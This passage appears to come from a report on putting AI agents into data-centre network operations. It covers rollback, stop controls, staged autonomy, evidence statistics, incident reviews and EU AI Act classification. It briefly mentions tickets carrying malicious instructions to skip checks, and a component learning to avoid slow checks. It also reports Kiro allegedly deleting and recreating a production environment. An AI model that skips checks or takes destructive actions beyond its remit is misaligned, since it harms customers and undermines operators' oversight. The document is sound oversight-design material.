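Comparing rack 7 with similar racks helps to separate the effect of the drain from other changes. Suppose that after the drain, failed requests rise from 40 to 60 per 100,000 at rack 7, and from 20 to 60 at the other racks over the same minutes. Something other than the drain probably caused the rise, so the rise at rack 7 is not a good reason to undo the drain. Rack 7 had a higher failure rate than the other racks before the drain and now has the same rate.

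Service measures don't show the loss of spare capacity, which customers notice only when another link fails. They also miss any harm that begins after the monitoring period. If the measurements stop arriving, the controller should treat the check as failed, because the change may have cut off the monitoring.

### Rollback

Rolling back the drain brings back the original packet loss, so it makes sense only if the drain did more harm than the fault.

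To reverse a change, the controller needs a record of the old settings and a way to reach the equipment. Some routers can start a timer before a change and restore their old settings unless the controller confirms the change in time. This helps if the change has cut the router off from the controller. Restoring the settings can't bring back dropped calls or lost data.

Rollback can also fail when it depends on the system that broke. @Scale, the site of Meta's engineering conference, describes a faulty update to a scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs across a data centre. The scheduler stopped a service it needed, then broke down. Engineers couldn't undo the update because the normal way to do so required the scheduler. Meta had released the update in stages, so the failure affected only one data centre, which engineers could drain.

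### A stop control

Operators need a control that blocks new automatic drains, for one class of actions or all of them. It has to act on the controller, because an agent might already have sent several requests.

The company also has to decide what happens to unfinished actions. If the controller has raised the link's routing cost but not yet shut the ports, it can safely leave the link in that state. But stopping halfway through a software installation could leave a router unable to start.

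Bilal and colleagues suggest that an agent should also stop itself when required evidence is missing, observations keep contradicting each other, a check fails, or it has used up its budget of time, tool calls or text. A budget works only if every step uses some of it. An agent that keeps producing empty plans could run forever without reaching a limit on tool calls, so it needs a time limit as well.

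A stop control prevents further changes but doesn't reverse earlier ones. It also stops useful repairs, so someone has to take over that work until the automation is back.

### Why the component can't be allowed to skip the checks

Bilal and colleagues use the term "verification wall" for the checks that an agent can't bypass between proposing an action and carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system's authority should match what it can infer and what it can verify. If an agent correctly infers that a board in router B is failing but can't verify that the other racks can do without the router, it shouldn't have the authority to drain the router.

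If the component could skip the checks, it might do so when they are needed. A component that has confused rack 12 with rack 7 could wrongly conclude that there is plenty of capacity and no need to check. A ticket could contain malicious instructions to skip the checks. A component that engineers train to repair faults quickly might learn to avoid slow checks.

An instruction to the agent isn't a gate, so the company has to separate proposing from acting technically:

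- The component's account can submit proposals but can't change any device.
- The controller takes its own measurements and doesn't rely on the figures in the proposal.
- The component can't edit the rules, the caps or the log.
- Each check applies to the exact command that will run, and any later change to the command requires a new check.

In an emergency, people may need to bypass a faulty check. Only named operators should be able to do this, through a separate login that the component can't use. Even when the component and the controller are separate, both can make the same mistake if they read the same faulty map.

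### When two correct loops undo each other's changes

A network usually has several closed loops, and each can work correctly alone but cause trouble together. Suppose one loop drains any link that loses more than one packet in ten thousand. Another keeps links below 80% full, and puts drained links back into service if a rack needs the capacity. Rack 7 is sending 260 Gb/s:

| Time | Loop | Measurement | Action | Result |
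|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Fault repair | One packet in 1,000 lost | Drains the link to router B | Three links, 87% full |
| 09:05 | Capacity | Links more than 80% full | Restores the link | Four links, 65% full |
| 09:10 | Fault repair | One packet in 1,000 lost | Drains the link again | Three links, 87% full |
| 09:15 | Capacity | Links more than 80% full | Restores the link again | Four links, 65% full |

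Each loop achieves its own goal every time, but together they make 12 changes an hour and never settle. Testing either loop alone would not reveal the problem. Longer waiting times would slow the cycle but not end it.

The company has to decide which goal takes priority. At 260 Gb/s the three good links can carry all the traffic, so it is better to keep the faulty link out and let the others run fuller than usual. At 320 Gb/s the good links would be 20 Gb/s short, and using the faulty link would probably do less harm than leaving it out. One controller could make this comparison for both loops. Alternatively, the fault-repair loop could reserve the link for two hours, during which the capacity loop can request its return but can't restore it.

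Loops can also conflict without changing the same link. At night, an energy-saving loop might switch off rack 7's link to router D just as the fault-repair loop drains its link to router B. Either action alone would leave 300 Gb/s, but together they leave 200, which is too little for morning traffic. A cap shared by the loops, rather than a separate cap for each, would prevent this.

### Four incidents

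Google Cloud (2019), Facebook (2021) and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describe large outages in which safeguards failed. All three incidents involved conventional automation, not AI, so they do not show how often an AI component proposes a wrong action. They are still relevant because an AI component's actions would pass through similar controllers, checks and recovery tools.

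The fourth incident involved an AI tool, and Amazon disputes the press account of it.

| Incident | Automatic step | Safeguard that failed | Duration | What slowed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2019 | Maintenance software stopped network control programs | Separation between locations | 3 h 19 min to 4 h 25 min, depending on region | Congested tools, lost configuration data |
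| Facebook, October 2021 | Name servers withdrew their routes | Audit of a maintenance command | About 6 hours | No remote access, slow entry to buildings, gradual restart |
| AWS, October 2025 | One program overwrote a new plan with an old one, and another deleted it | Check that the plan was new | 14 h 32 min, including knock-on failures | Manual repair, backlogs, no procedure for one failure |
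| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, according to press reports | Access permissions | 13 hours in press reports, "brief" according to Amazon | Not public |

### Google Cloud, June 2019

Google uses software to move or stop programs before maintenance in a data centre. Three errors combined: the programs that control the network were set to stop during maintenance, the clusters that ran them were eligible for a rare type of maintenance, and a bug let the maintenance software stop several clusters at once, even in different places.

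At 11:45 on 2 June, maintenance began in one location, and the software stopped network control programs in several locations. Google Cloud had designed the network to keep running without these programs for a time, but after a few minutes, routes between the affected locations disappeared and the remaining links became congested.

Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to compete for the same congested network. They halted the maintenance software at 13:01, but full service did not return until 16:10 because stopping the software did not restore the control programs. Google first had to rebuild and redistribute the programs' lost configuration data.

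Google's repairs included storing that data in each location, which it expected to make recovery about ten times faster. It also planned to make its cluster software reject such maintenance requests "regardless of origin". Because the system that receives the requests enforces this limit, it applies to every program and person that sends one. At the example data centre, the controller should likewise enforce the cap on drained links, whether the request comes from an agent, a script or an operator.

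### Facebook, October 2021

During routine maintenance, someone at Facebook issued a command to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network between its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a later talk by an engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

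An automatic reaction then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, announce routes that the rest of the internet uses to reach them. If a name server can't contact the data centres, it withdraws its announcement because its own connection is probably faulty. This is sensible when a single site has a problem. With the backbone down, the name servers at every site withdrew their announcements and became unreachable, although they were still working.

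Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021) reports that the failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used for repairs, so technicians had to work inside the data centres. According to PBS, the buildings were hard to enter and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Once the backbone was working again, Facebook restored services gradually because power use in individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden increase could have damaged electrical systems.

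Facebook hasn't said what the command was or how the audit tool failed, and a spokesman had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool. A separate cap in the routers' controller might have limited the damage if it didn't have the same bug. For the example data centre, the practical precaution is to keep a connection to the routers that doesn't depend on the network they serve, and to test it regularly.

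### AWS, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Software called the Planner regularly writes plans that list which machines should answer at DynamoDB's addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that a failure of one doesn't stop the updates. On 19 October the failure developed as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It was, so the Enactor began to apply it, but then met unusually long delays.

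2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.

3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.

4. The second Enactor cleaned up old plans and deleted the one that had just come back into use. The main address now led nowhere.

5. The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply another plan. People had to repair it by hand.

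Both Enactors followed their rules, so this was also a conflict between automatic processes that each worked alone. Each Enactor should have checked and replaced the plan in a single step, making the change only if the plan in use was still the one it had checked against. The clean-up should also have skipped any plan in use.

AWS restored the address records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the effects continued for almost 12 more hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each one regularly, which it couldn't do without DynamoDB. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many servers to check in with that the check-ins timed out before it could finish them, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

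New servers then went into service before their network settings arrived. Their health checks alternated between failing and passing, and automatic failover, which moves traffic away from equipment that appears unhealthy, took working capacity out of service. Engineers disabled failover from 09:36 to 14:09 to prevent these unnecessary removals, which also meant going without automatic protection against real failures.

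Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also announced a "velocity control" that, like a cap on drained links, would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

According to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees say that AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which was normally required.

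Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption and blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries.

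The two explanations are compatible. Kiro may have chosen a destructive action, and the permissions may have allowed it to take effect. Amazon is right that any tool or person with those permissions could have caused the same damage. But a person might not have chosen to delete the environment, so using an agent may still have made the mistake more likely.

The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about a second incident. The newspaper reports two outages involving AI tools, while Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the newspaper also quotes Amazon as saying the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", so there may have been an incident that the two classify differently. Both reported outages are separate from the retail incident of March 2026, in which an engineer followed advice based on an outdated wiki.

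The public accounts leave out whether the engineer approved the deletion. If so, the action was semi-automated and the review failed. If not, Kiro acted automatically when the company expected it to ask for approval. The reason for the long recovery is also unknown. The Decoder mentions an internal postmortem, but AWS promises public summaries only for events with broad and significant effects on customers.

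Amazon has since added "mandatory peer review for production access", which could mean that a colleague reviews each change or only the decision to grant access. The second would not stop an agent from misusing access it already has. At the example data centre, giving the agent its own account would be safer. If it uses the operator's account, it can restart router B whenever the operator can, even if its task is only to drain a link.

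## Changing an action from approval to automatic, and back

Limits and rollback reduce the harm from a wrong automatic action, but the network company must still decide when a type of action is ready to run without approval, and when to require approval again. The log of past approvals is misleading evidence for both decisions, although it is the most convenient.

### The four stages

A class of decisions usually passes through four stages. Johnston, Niemöller and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous network operations*, an article from the equipment maker Ericsson, call them observe, recommend, execute with approval and full auto. For draining a link, they could work like this:

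| Stage | What happens | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The component records a recommendation that operators can't see | How often it is right when it has no influence on the operator |
| Advice only | The operator sees the recommendation and drains the link by hand | Whether operators understand and use the advice |
| Semi-automated | The system drains the link after approval | Whether the commands, checks and rollback work |
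| Fully automated, within limits | The system drains links without approval, at first on four racks | What happens when nobody checks beforehand |

The silent stage gives the cleanest comparison with operators. If the component would have drained rack 7's link while the operator drained router B, neither choice can be assumed correct, but a technician who finds a failed board can settle the question. From the second stage on, agreement is weaker evidence because the operator may have followed the advice.

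The last stage can start with one link at a time and only in working hours. Extending it to nights or to all 32 racks needs separate evidence. Some actions can't follow this sequence. Switching to a backup path takes milliseconds, so it can't go through an approval stage, and the company has to test it in a laboratory instead.

### ETSI's procedure for switching modes

The 2023 edition of the ENI standard from ETSI (2023) sets out how a class of decisions moves between recommendation mode, in which the ENI system only proposes actions, and management mode, in which it sends commands:

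1. A trusted party requests the change. This can be the user, the designated entity or software acting for either. The ENI system can also request it.

2. The assisted system, which is the controller in the example data centre, checks whether it supports that mode for that class. If it doesn't, it refuses.

3. If it does, it analyses whether the change is acceptable. If not, either side may start a negotiation.

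4. Once they agree, the assisted system or its designated entity notifies the ENI system that the change is allowed.

The designated entity can use this procedure for one category of action that it has verified, such as link drains, and leave the others in recommendation mode. ETSI's description of the modes doesn't define "verified", so the company has to set its own standard of evidence. The description also allows an assisted system to determine whether it can switch modes, and the system's manager may learn of the change only afterwards. The company should let only named people approve a move to management mode, so that a controller can't increase automation before anyone knows about it.

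Making an action automatic too early can cause an outage, while returning it to approval unnecessarily only causes delay. So although ETSI sees no conceptual difference between the two changes, the return to approval shouldn't depend on a negotiation or on a reply from the ENI system. The standard specifies an exception for when a message doesn't arrive or the ENI system can't change mode, but the system could still be sending commands at that point. The controller should stop accepting those commands as soon as an operator withdraws permission.

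### How many correct decisions are enough?

Suppose the company wants to automate router drains. With the costs used earlier, the component's error rate must be below 2.5%. If the rate were exactly 2.5%, the chance of *n* independent decisions all being right would be 0.975ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 119. After 119 decisions without an error, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.5%.

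If there are *k* errors, the company needs the smallest *n* for which

*Σ C(n, i) eⁱ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k*

where *e* is the error rate to rule out and *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* decisions from *n*. The results are:

| Error rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the threshold for a link drain) | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
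| 2.5% (the threshold for a router drain) | 119 | 188 | 250 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Eleven decisions would be enough for the link because draining it wrongly does little harm compared with waiting. However, the threshold is valid only if errors don't repeat across devices, so a limit of 5% would be safer.

A good component often fails a short test. If its true error rate is 1%, it has only a 30% chance of making 119 decisions without an error, but a 54% chance of passing a test of 250 decisions that allows up to two errors.

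The company has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose it plans a test of 119 decisions, sees one error and extends the test to 188. A component with an error rate of exactly 2.5% then has two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly accepting it rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

Rare actions may never produce enough evidence. If the component recommends 30 router drains a year, collecting 119 decisions would take about four years. In that time the company will probably install new router software and a new model, so the early results may no longer apply. The company could combine results from several data centres with the same equipment. Sandbox tests can add cases, but they don't show how often the component is right about faults in the live network.

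### Similar faults on the same day

The calculation assumes that each decision is a separate test. Suppose 40 optical modules from one faulty batch overheat on a hot afternoon, and the component correctly recommends draining all 40 links. All 40 recommendations address the same problem, so if the component had misread the pattern, it would probably have gotten all of them wrong.

A standard correction from survey statistics reduces the count:

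*effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Here *m* is the number of decisions in each event, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same event. *ρ* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. For 120 decisions from 12 events with 10 decisions each, and *ρ* at 0.5, the effective number is 120/5.5, or about 22. If there are no errors, 22 decisions can rule out only error rates above about 13%.

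*ρ* is hard to estimate when there have been no errors. The cautious choice is to count each event once, which leaves 12 decisions and rules out only error rates above 22%.

The cases also have to resemble those the system will handle alone. If 119 correct router drains all followed power faults, they provide little evidence that the system will drain routers correctly when a board is failing.

### Why approvals are poor evidence

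An approval shows that an operator didn't object, which is different from the recommendation being right. Suppose the component makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them, or 5%, are wrong. What the log shows depends on the operators' catch rate:

| Catch rate | Wrong recommendations rejected | Share rejected in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 4% |
| 20% | 10 | 1% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

The component is equally unreliable in all three rows, but it looks more reliable when operators check less. If operators catch only 20% of errors, a company that treats the rejection rate as the error rate would measure 1%, well below the 2.5% limit for routers, when the true rate is 5%. It would then remove the approval step based on approvals that operators had given with little thought.

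Operators also reject good recommendations, which distorts the log in the other direction. If they reject 3% of the 950 correct recommendations, the log gains about 29 rejections, and the share of recommendations rejected rises from 1% to 3.9%. This is closer to the true error rate only by coincidence, because the added rejections are of correct recommendations.

### Verified outcomes, blind review and planted cases

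The best evidence of whether an action was correct is what was wrong with the equipment. After a drain, the company needs to know whether the technician found a bad module or fibre, and whether other ports on the same board failed in the following days. Knowing that the packet loss stopped isn't enough, because draining a link stops its losses whatever the cause.

Some outcomes remain unclear, for example when a suspect module works perfectly in the laboratory. These may be the hardest cases, so leaving them out could make the component look more accurate than it is. The company can instead report a worst case, counting every unclear outcome as wrong. If 6 of 119 outcomes are unclear and the rest are right, up to 5% of decisions could be wrong.

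In a blind review, an experienced engineer chooses an action using the evidence available at the time, without seeing the recommendation or the operator's decision. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, suppose engineers review a random 200 of the 990 approved ones and find 8 wrong. This suggests about 40 wrong approvals in total. If the 10 rejections were justified, the estimate is 50 wrong recommendations, or 5%, which could not be worked out from the log alone. A faulty sensor can mislead the reviewers as well as the component, so a technician's finding should take precedence over the reviewers' judgement.

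The company can use planted cases to measure the operators' catch rate, then correct the log with it. If operators catch 8 of 40 planted mistakes, 10 rejections of real recommendations suggest that about 50 were wrong. The 95% interval for the catch rate is about 10% to 35%, so the number of wrong recommendations could be from 29 to 95. Even 29 is above the limit for routers. The range doesn't account for chance variation in the 10 rejections, and it would be too low if real mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones.

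### When to require approval again

In their draft for financial firms, Hsu and colleagues attach a list to every claim that an agent is reliable, setting out which changes would end the claim. They distinguish changes that void it completely, changes that require a partial retest and changes that have no effect. A network company could write a similar list for link drains:

| Trigger | Why it matters | Response |
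|---|---|---|
| Router software upgrade | Counters and commands may work differently | Require approval on upgraded routers until a retest |
| New model version | Earlier results describe the old version | Replay past incidents, run silently, then require approval |
| Missing data | The controller can't confirm the evidence | Send the case to an operator; move the whole class if the gaps continue |
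| Rise in rollbacks | Something has changed, even if the cause is unknown | Require approval while engineers investigate |
| Unfamiliar fault | Past results don't cover it | Send the case to an operator |

The company knows about its own upgrades in advance, so it can require approval before they begin. A supplier that hosts the model might update it without notice. The contract should forbid this, and the system should record the model version with every recommendation.

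Returning an action to approval because of a rise in rollbacks requires a numerical limit. Suppose the system normally rolls back 2% of its drains, and the company requires approval again if there are four or more rollbacks in a block of 50. At the normal rate, about 1.8% of blocks would reach that limit by chance, which at 400 drains a year is about one false alarm every seven years. If the true rate rises to 10%, each block has about a 75% chance of triggering the rule. By then the system may have carried out several bad drains, so a single drain that seriously harms customers should also be a trigger.

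Slow changes, such as growing traffic, may not set off any trigger. Hsu and colleagues mention that a claim could expire after a fixed number of days unless someone confirms or retests it. Johnston and colleagues also want operators to be able to pause or roll back autonomy during anomalies and compliance audits.

The company should be able to withdraw automation quickly, but should restore it only after fixing the cause and testing again. Otherwise a class of actions could switch back and forth between automatic and approval while the fault remains. The company also has to plan for the extra approvals. An operator can manage eight link drains a week, but if a trigger withdraws automation during a large incident, one operator could receive dozens of requests at once.

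### Taking over in the middle of an incident

Suppose a board in router B is slowly failing. The system drains one affected link, then a second and a third. Each drain succeeds without customers noticing. When a fourth link starts to lose packets, the system detects an unfamiliar pattern and alerts an operator, who has had no reason to look at router B all morning.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants. Automatic control can compensate for a developing failure so well that people don't see the trend until it is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the automation should also monitor for unusual movements in what it controls. For router B, the system should alert an operator after the second drain on the same board, even though both drains worked.

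Bainbridge also observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly lacks this picture and must act on minimal information. The handover should therefore buy time. The controller can stop new drains and leave the completed ones in place, while routers continue to use backup paths when a link fails outright. The message to the operator could read:

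> Links from racks 7, 15 and 21 to router B are out of service. Rack 26's link began losing packets at 08:56. All four use the same board. Every rack has enough capacity now, but rack 15 will run short at 10:00 if it loses another link. No new drains will start without approval.

This covers what the system has changed, what it suspects and how long the operator has to think.

Hsu and colleagues regard the handover as the main risk for an agent that works alone and calls a person when it is uncertain. They argue that an agent with more autonomy and a tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human fallback. However, a safe state only gives people more time to respond. If nobody does, the board in router B will continue to fail.

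### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge argues more broadly that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. These are often the abnormal cases, which call for more skill than usual, but operators no longer do the routine work through which they acquired and maintained that skill.

For example, suppose ten operators share 400 link faults a year, or 40 each. If automation handles all but the 20 most unusual, each operator gets two a year, both difficult. Operators who learned the work by hand may cope well for a while. Bainbridge warned that later generations can't be expected to have the same skills, so a company could see good results for years before the problem appeared. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

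She based this on industrial plants and aircraft, where some of the skills are physical. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two of them practised with all the relevant aids off. They had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

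The pilots also reported thinking about unrelated matters 20% of the time on autopilot, but only 7% when flying fully by hand. Those whose thoughts wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues can't establish that the wandering caused the worse performance, because they studied only 16 pilots and didn't experimentally vary how much their thoughts wandered. Still, network operations consist almost entirely of mental tasks. Operators are probably more likely to forget how to tell a bad board from a bad module than how to type a drain command.

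### Do practice drills help?

The clearest evidence comes from *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018). It reports three experiments, each with 80 engineering students who learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, the students practised the task again, took a test on it, rehearsed it mentally or did nothing. After another week, they all repeated the start-up without help. Refresher sessions reduced mistakes in all three versions of the task, and practice reduced them most.

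The sessions took only about 30 minutes. But the students were novices who repeated a known procedure after two weeks, whereas an experienced operator may have to diagnose a new fault after a year.

Studies of trainees in other fields had similar results. In *What should I do now?*, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergencies after virtual-reality refresher training. *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* found that students' practical skills had declined two months after a refresher course, with average examination scores falling from 16.3 to 14.8. Their knowledge scores and speed in starting ventilation improved between the two courses, so a written test might have missed the decline.

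A network company could start by giving each operator a 30-minute drill every two months, then adjust the interval based on its own results. For ten operators, the drills would take a total of 30 hours a year. In each drill, the operator should diagnose a replayed incident without the component's recommendation. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so the drills should teach general methods, such as testing neighbouring ports before blaming a link. Some drills should start partway through an incident, with several links already drained.

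### Companies that let systems act alone

Public accounts of automatic operation vary in how much they reveal. Three of the companies mentioned earlier compare as follows:

| Company | What runs automatically | What stays with people or outside the claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | Detecting and resolving weaknesses in its Spanish IP network, one of 12 Level 4 use cases at the end of 2025 | Part of setting the goals, under TM Forum's definition of Level 4 | Apparently the company itself |
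| Digital Nasional Berhad | Handling three categories of faults in its 5G radio network | Two other fault categories, which the validation doesn't cover | A Level 4 validation; the company itself for the share of incidents covered |
| Microsoft | Naming the cause of Azure network incidents and triggering repairs when the evidence is sufficient | Incidents with missing or contradictory evidence | The 2026 paper on its CoreSec system |

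Microsoft's case comes closest to the evidence a company would need, because the paper reports how often CoreSec triggered a wrong repair. However, the engineers' review was not blind. The other two companies' Level 4 ratings don't show what share of actions were right.

Rakuten Mobile in Japan has also introduced Level 4 automation in its network operations centre, according to its subsidiary Rakuten Symphony, which sells network software. In TelecomTV's *Rakuten Symphony on the real journey to Level 4 autonomy* (2026), Rakuten Symphony executive Gaurav Jain says that the process and software are in place, but that there is apprehension inside the company because the available models are "only up to 80%", apparently a reference to their accuracy, and because of the number of tokens they use. Suppliers usually charge for language models by the token, a unit of text, so cost can be a reason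 to move a task away from a language model even if its decisions are good. For a familiar fault like the one on rack 7's link, a fixed rule could continue to drain the link automatically at almost no cost per decision.

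## Keeping records and meeting legal duties

A network company needs records of past decisions to judge whether an action is ready to run automatically, to find out why a drain went wrong and to answer a regulator's questions. Ordinary logs rarely contain enough detail for this. They may show that a port closed at 03:17, but not what evidence the component had or what the operator saw.

### What a decision record contains

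A decision record holds everything needed to reconstruct one decision months later without asking the people involved. That information is usually spread across several places, with the loss counts in the monitoring system, the operator's notes in the ticket and the commands in the controller. Each system should attach the same reference number to its entries. The record also needs a copy of the original readings, because a dashboard link will later show newer data.

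Suppose the operator who received the 03:10 request to drain rack 7's link first tested port 8 and then approved the drain. The record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence and its source | One packet in 1,000 lost since 03:00 (counters at both ends, read 03:09). Light at a fifth of normal (module sensor, 03:08). Errors on port 8 since 02:50. No readings from ports 5 and 6 since 02:30 |
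| Versions | Diagnosis model 4.2, drain policy 12, screen layout 7 |
| Options | The component ranked three: drain the link, wait for a technician, drain router B. The operator saw the first, with the choices approve, test port 8 first, or reject |
| Confidence | 95% that the drain is right. Of 100 past drains with this confidence, 88 were right |
| Approval | Operator 14 opened the request at 03:10:20, tested port 8 at 03:12 (no losses in a million packets) and approved at 03:15:50, after five and a half minutes |
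| Change proposed | Raise the routing cost from 10 to 65,535, wait until the link is empty, shut port 2 on the switch and port 7 on router B |
| Checks passed | Readings less than a minute old. Rack 7's other links can carry the expected 240 Gb/s. One other link out of service, limit four |
| Change made | Cost raised at 03:16:10, link empty at 03:17:30, switch port shut at 03:17:35. Router B didn't confirm the first command, so the controller repeated it, and port 7 closed at 03:18:20 |
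| Outcome | No rise in failed requests by 03:50. At 11:20 a technician found a failing optical module, and a loose cable on port 8. No more errors on the board that week. The drain was right |

The proposed change and the actual change need separate entries. Here they differ only by a repeated command, but an investigator with just the proposal would not know that port 7 stayed open 45 seconds longer than the switch port.

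The record also separates the options the component evaluated from those the operator saw. If the board had been failing after all, the company would need to know whether the screen had mentioned port 8. Running the model again wouldn't settle this, because its answer may differ. Prompting the model for an explanation wouldn't settle it either, because the model would generate new text about the decision rather than retrieve the old reasoning.

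An agent's evidence entry should include its queries and their results. Bilal and colleagues call this an evidence trace and treat it as an output to score separately, based on whether the queries could distinguish between the possible causes, what resources they used, and whether the results justified the action. Ten more readings of port 7, for example, would lengthen the trace without helping anyone decide whether the module or the board is bad.

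An automatic drain needs the same record, except that it names the rule that permitted the drain instead of the operator. The company should also record rejected proposals and cases in which the component made no recommendation, because it can't calculate error rates later without them. Collecting records of 119 router drains could take four years, so the company has reason to keep these records for at least that long, even if it deletes most of its telemetry much sooner.

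### Proving that an agent stayed within its limits

An auditor needs a record of what an agent did and a written limit to compare it with. Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract" for each degree of autonomy. It sets out the permitted tools, required evidence, checks, budget, duties for gradual release and rollback, and what the system has to record. A contract for link drains might allow 20 queries per fault and one drained link per rack. The controller still has to enforce these limits, for example by refusing to drain a second link in the same rack.

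TM Forum began a certification scheme for this kind of evidence in October 2026. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes the scheme, which TM Forum developed with the consulting firm Accenture and ten founding telecom companies. The scheme defines levels of trust, and TM Forum asks companies for evidence of their controls in four areas: policy, people, process and platform. Guy Lupo, who leads the work at TM Forum, told TelecomTV that a network can be at Level 4 "but not trusted". He thinks a company should be able to establish which agent acted, what it changed, what instructions it had and whether it had permission, and that logs alone are often not enough to establish this.

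In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of communication providers believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. Systems without such evidence may still be trustworthy. TM Forum also has an interest in the result because it offers the certificate.

TM Forum also held a competition in Dallas, where 40 teams built controls for a simulated autonomous network. The winning team, from the IT company Infosys, built controls that stopped any operation that crossed a preset limit and passed the decision to a person. The controls covered spending, event recording and gradual changes in performance. A simulation can show that such controls work technically. It is too early to know whether certified companies take fewer harmful actions than others, and a governance certificate wouldn't prove that any particular drain stayed within its limits.

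### When the EU AI Act covers network software

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says safety components directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. AI used solely for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component.

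The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, without a safety aspect, isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

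The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which was still the date in early October 2026. The requirements apply to systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The provision doesn't specify whether a new model version counts as a significant change, which is another reason to record versions.

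Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), point 2 applies only if the user is an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as a critical entity. Countries may identify providers of cloud services, data centres and public communications networks, among others.

### Does a tool that only recommends count?

Requiring an operator's approval doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because under the Commission's draft the intended purpose decides the classification, whether or not a human is involved. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human decision, but the Commission limits this exemption to general input, such as finding the relevant rules. A system that makes a specific recommendation for the case at hand doesn't qualify, so one that recommends "drain the link to router B"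 would not be exempt on this ground.

However, this matters only if the tool is a safety component in the first place, and most network tools probably aren't. The draft excludes systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise. The examples on the Commission's website, in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, point the same way for digital networks but are less consistent for electricity:

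| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Directly prevents physical damage and injury |
| Trouble-ticket management, network optimisation, forecasts of network load | No | No direct safety function |
| Traffic lights that adjust to road traffic | Yes | Directly limits physical harm on the road |
| Detection of anomalies in an electricity grid, to support decisions on stability or shutdowns | Yes | None given |
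| Warnings of power outages, on which grid operators can act | No | One precaution among several; the system doesn't act by itself |

The last two systems are hard to tell apart, since both detect a problem and leave the decision to a person. The reason given for the last one is also hard to reconcile with the draft's principle that human involvement has no effect. The difference may be how much safe operation depends on the tool, because the Commission describes the outage warnings as not essential.

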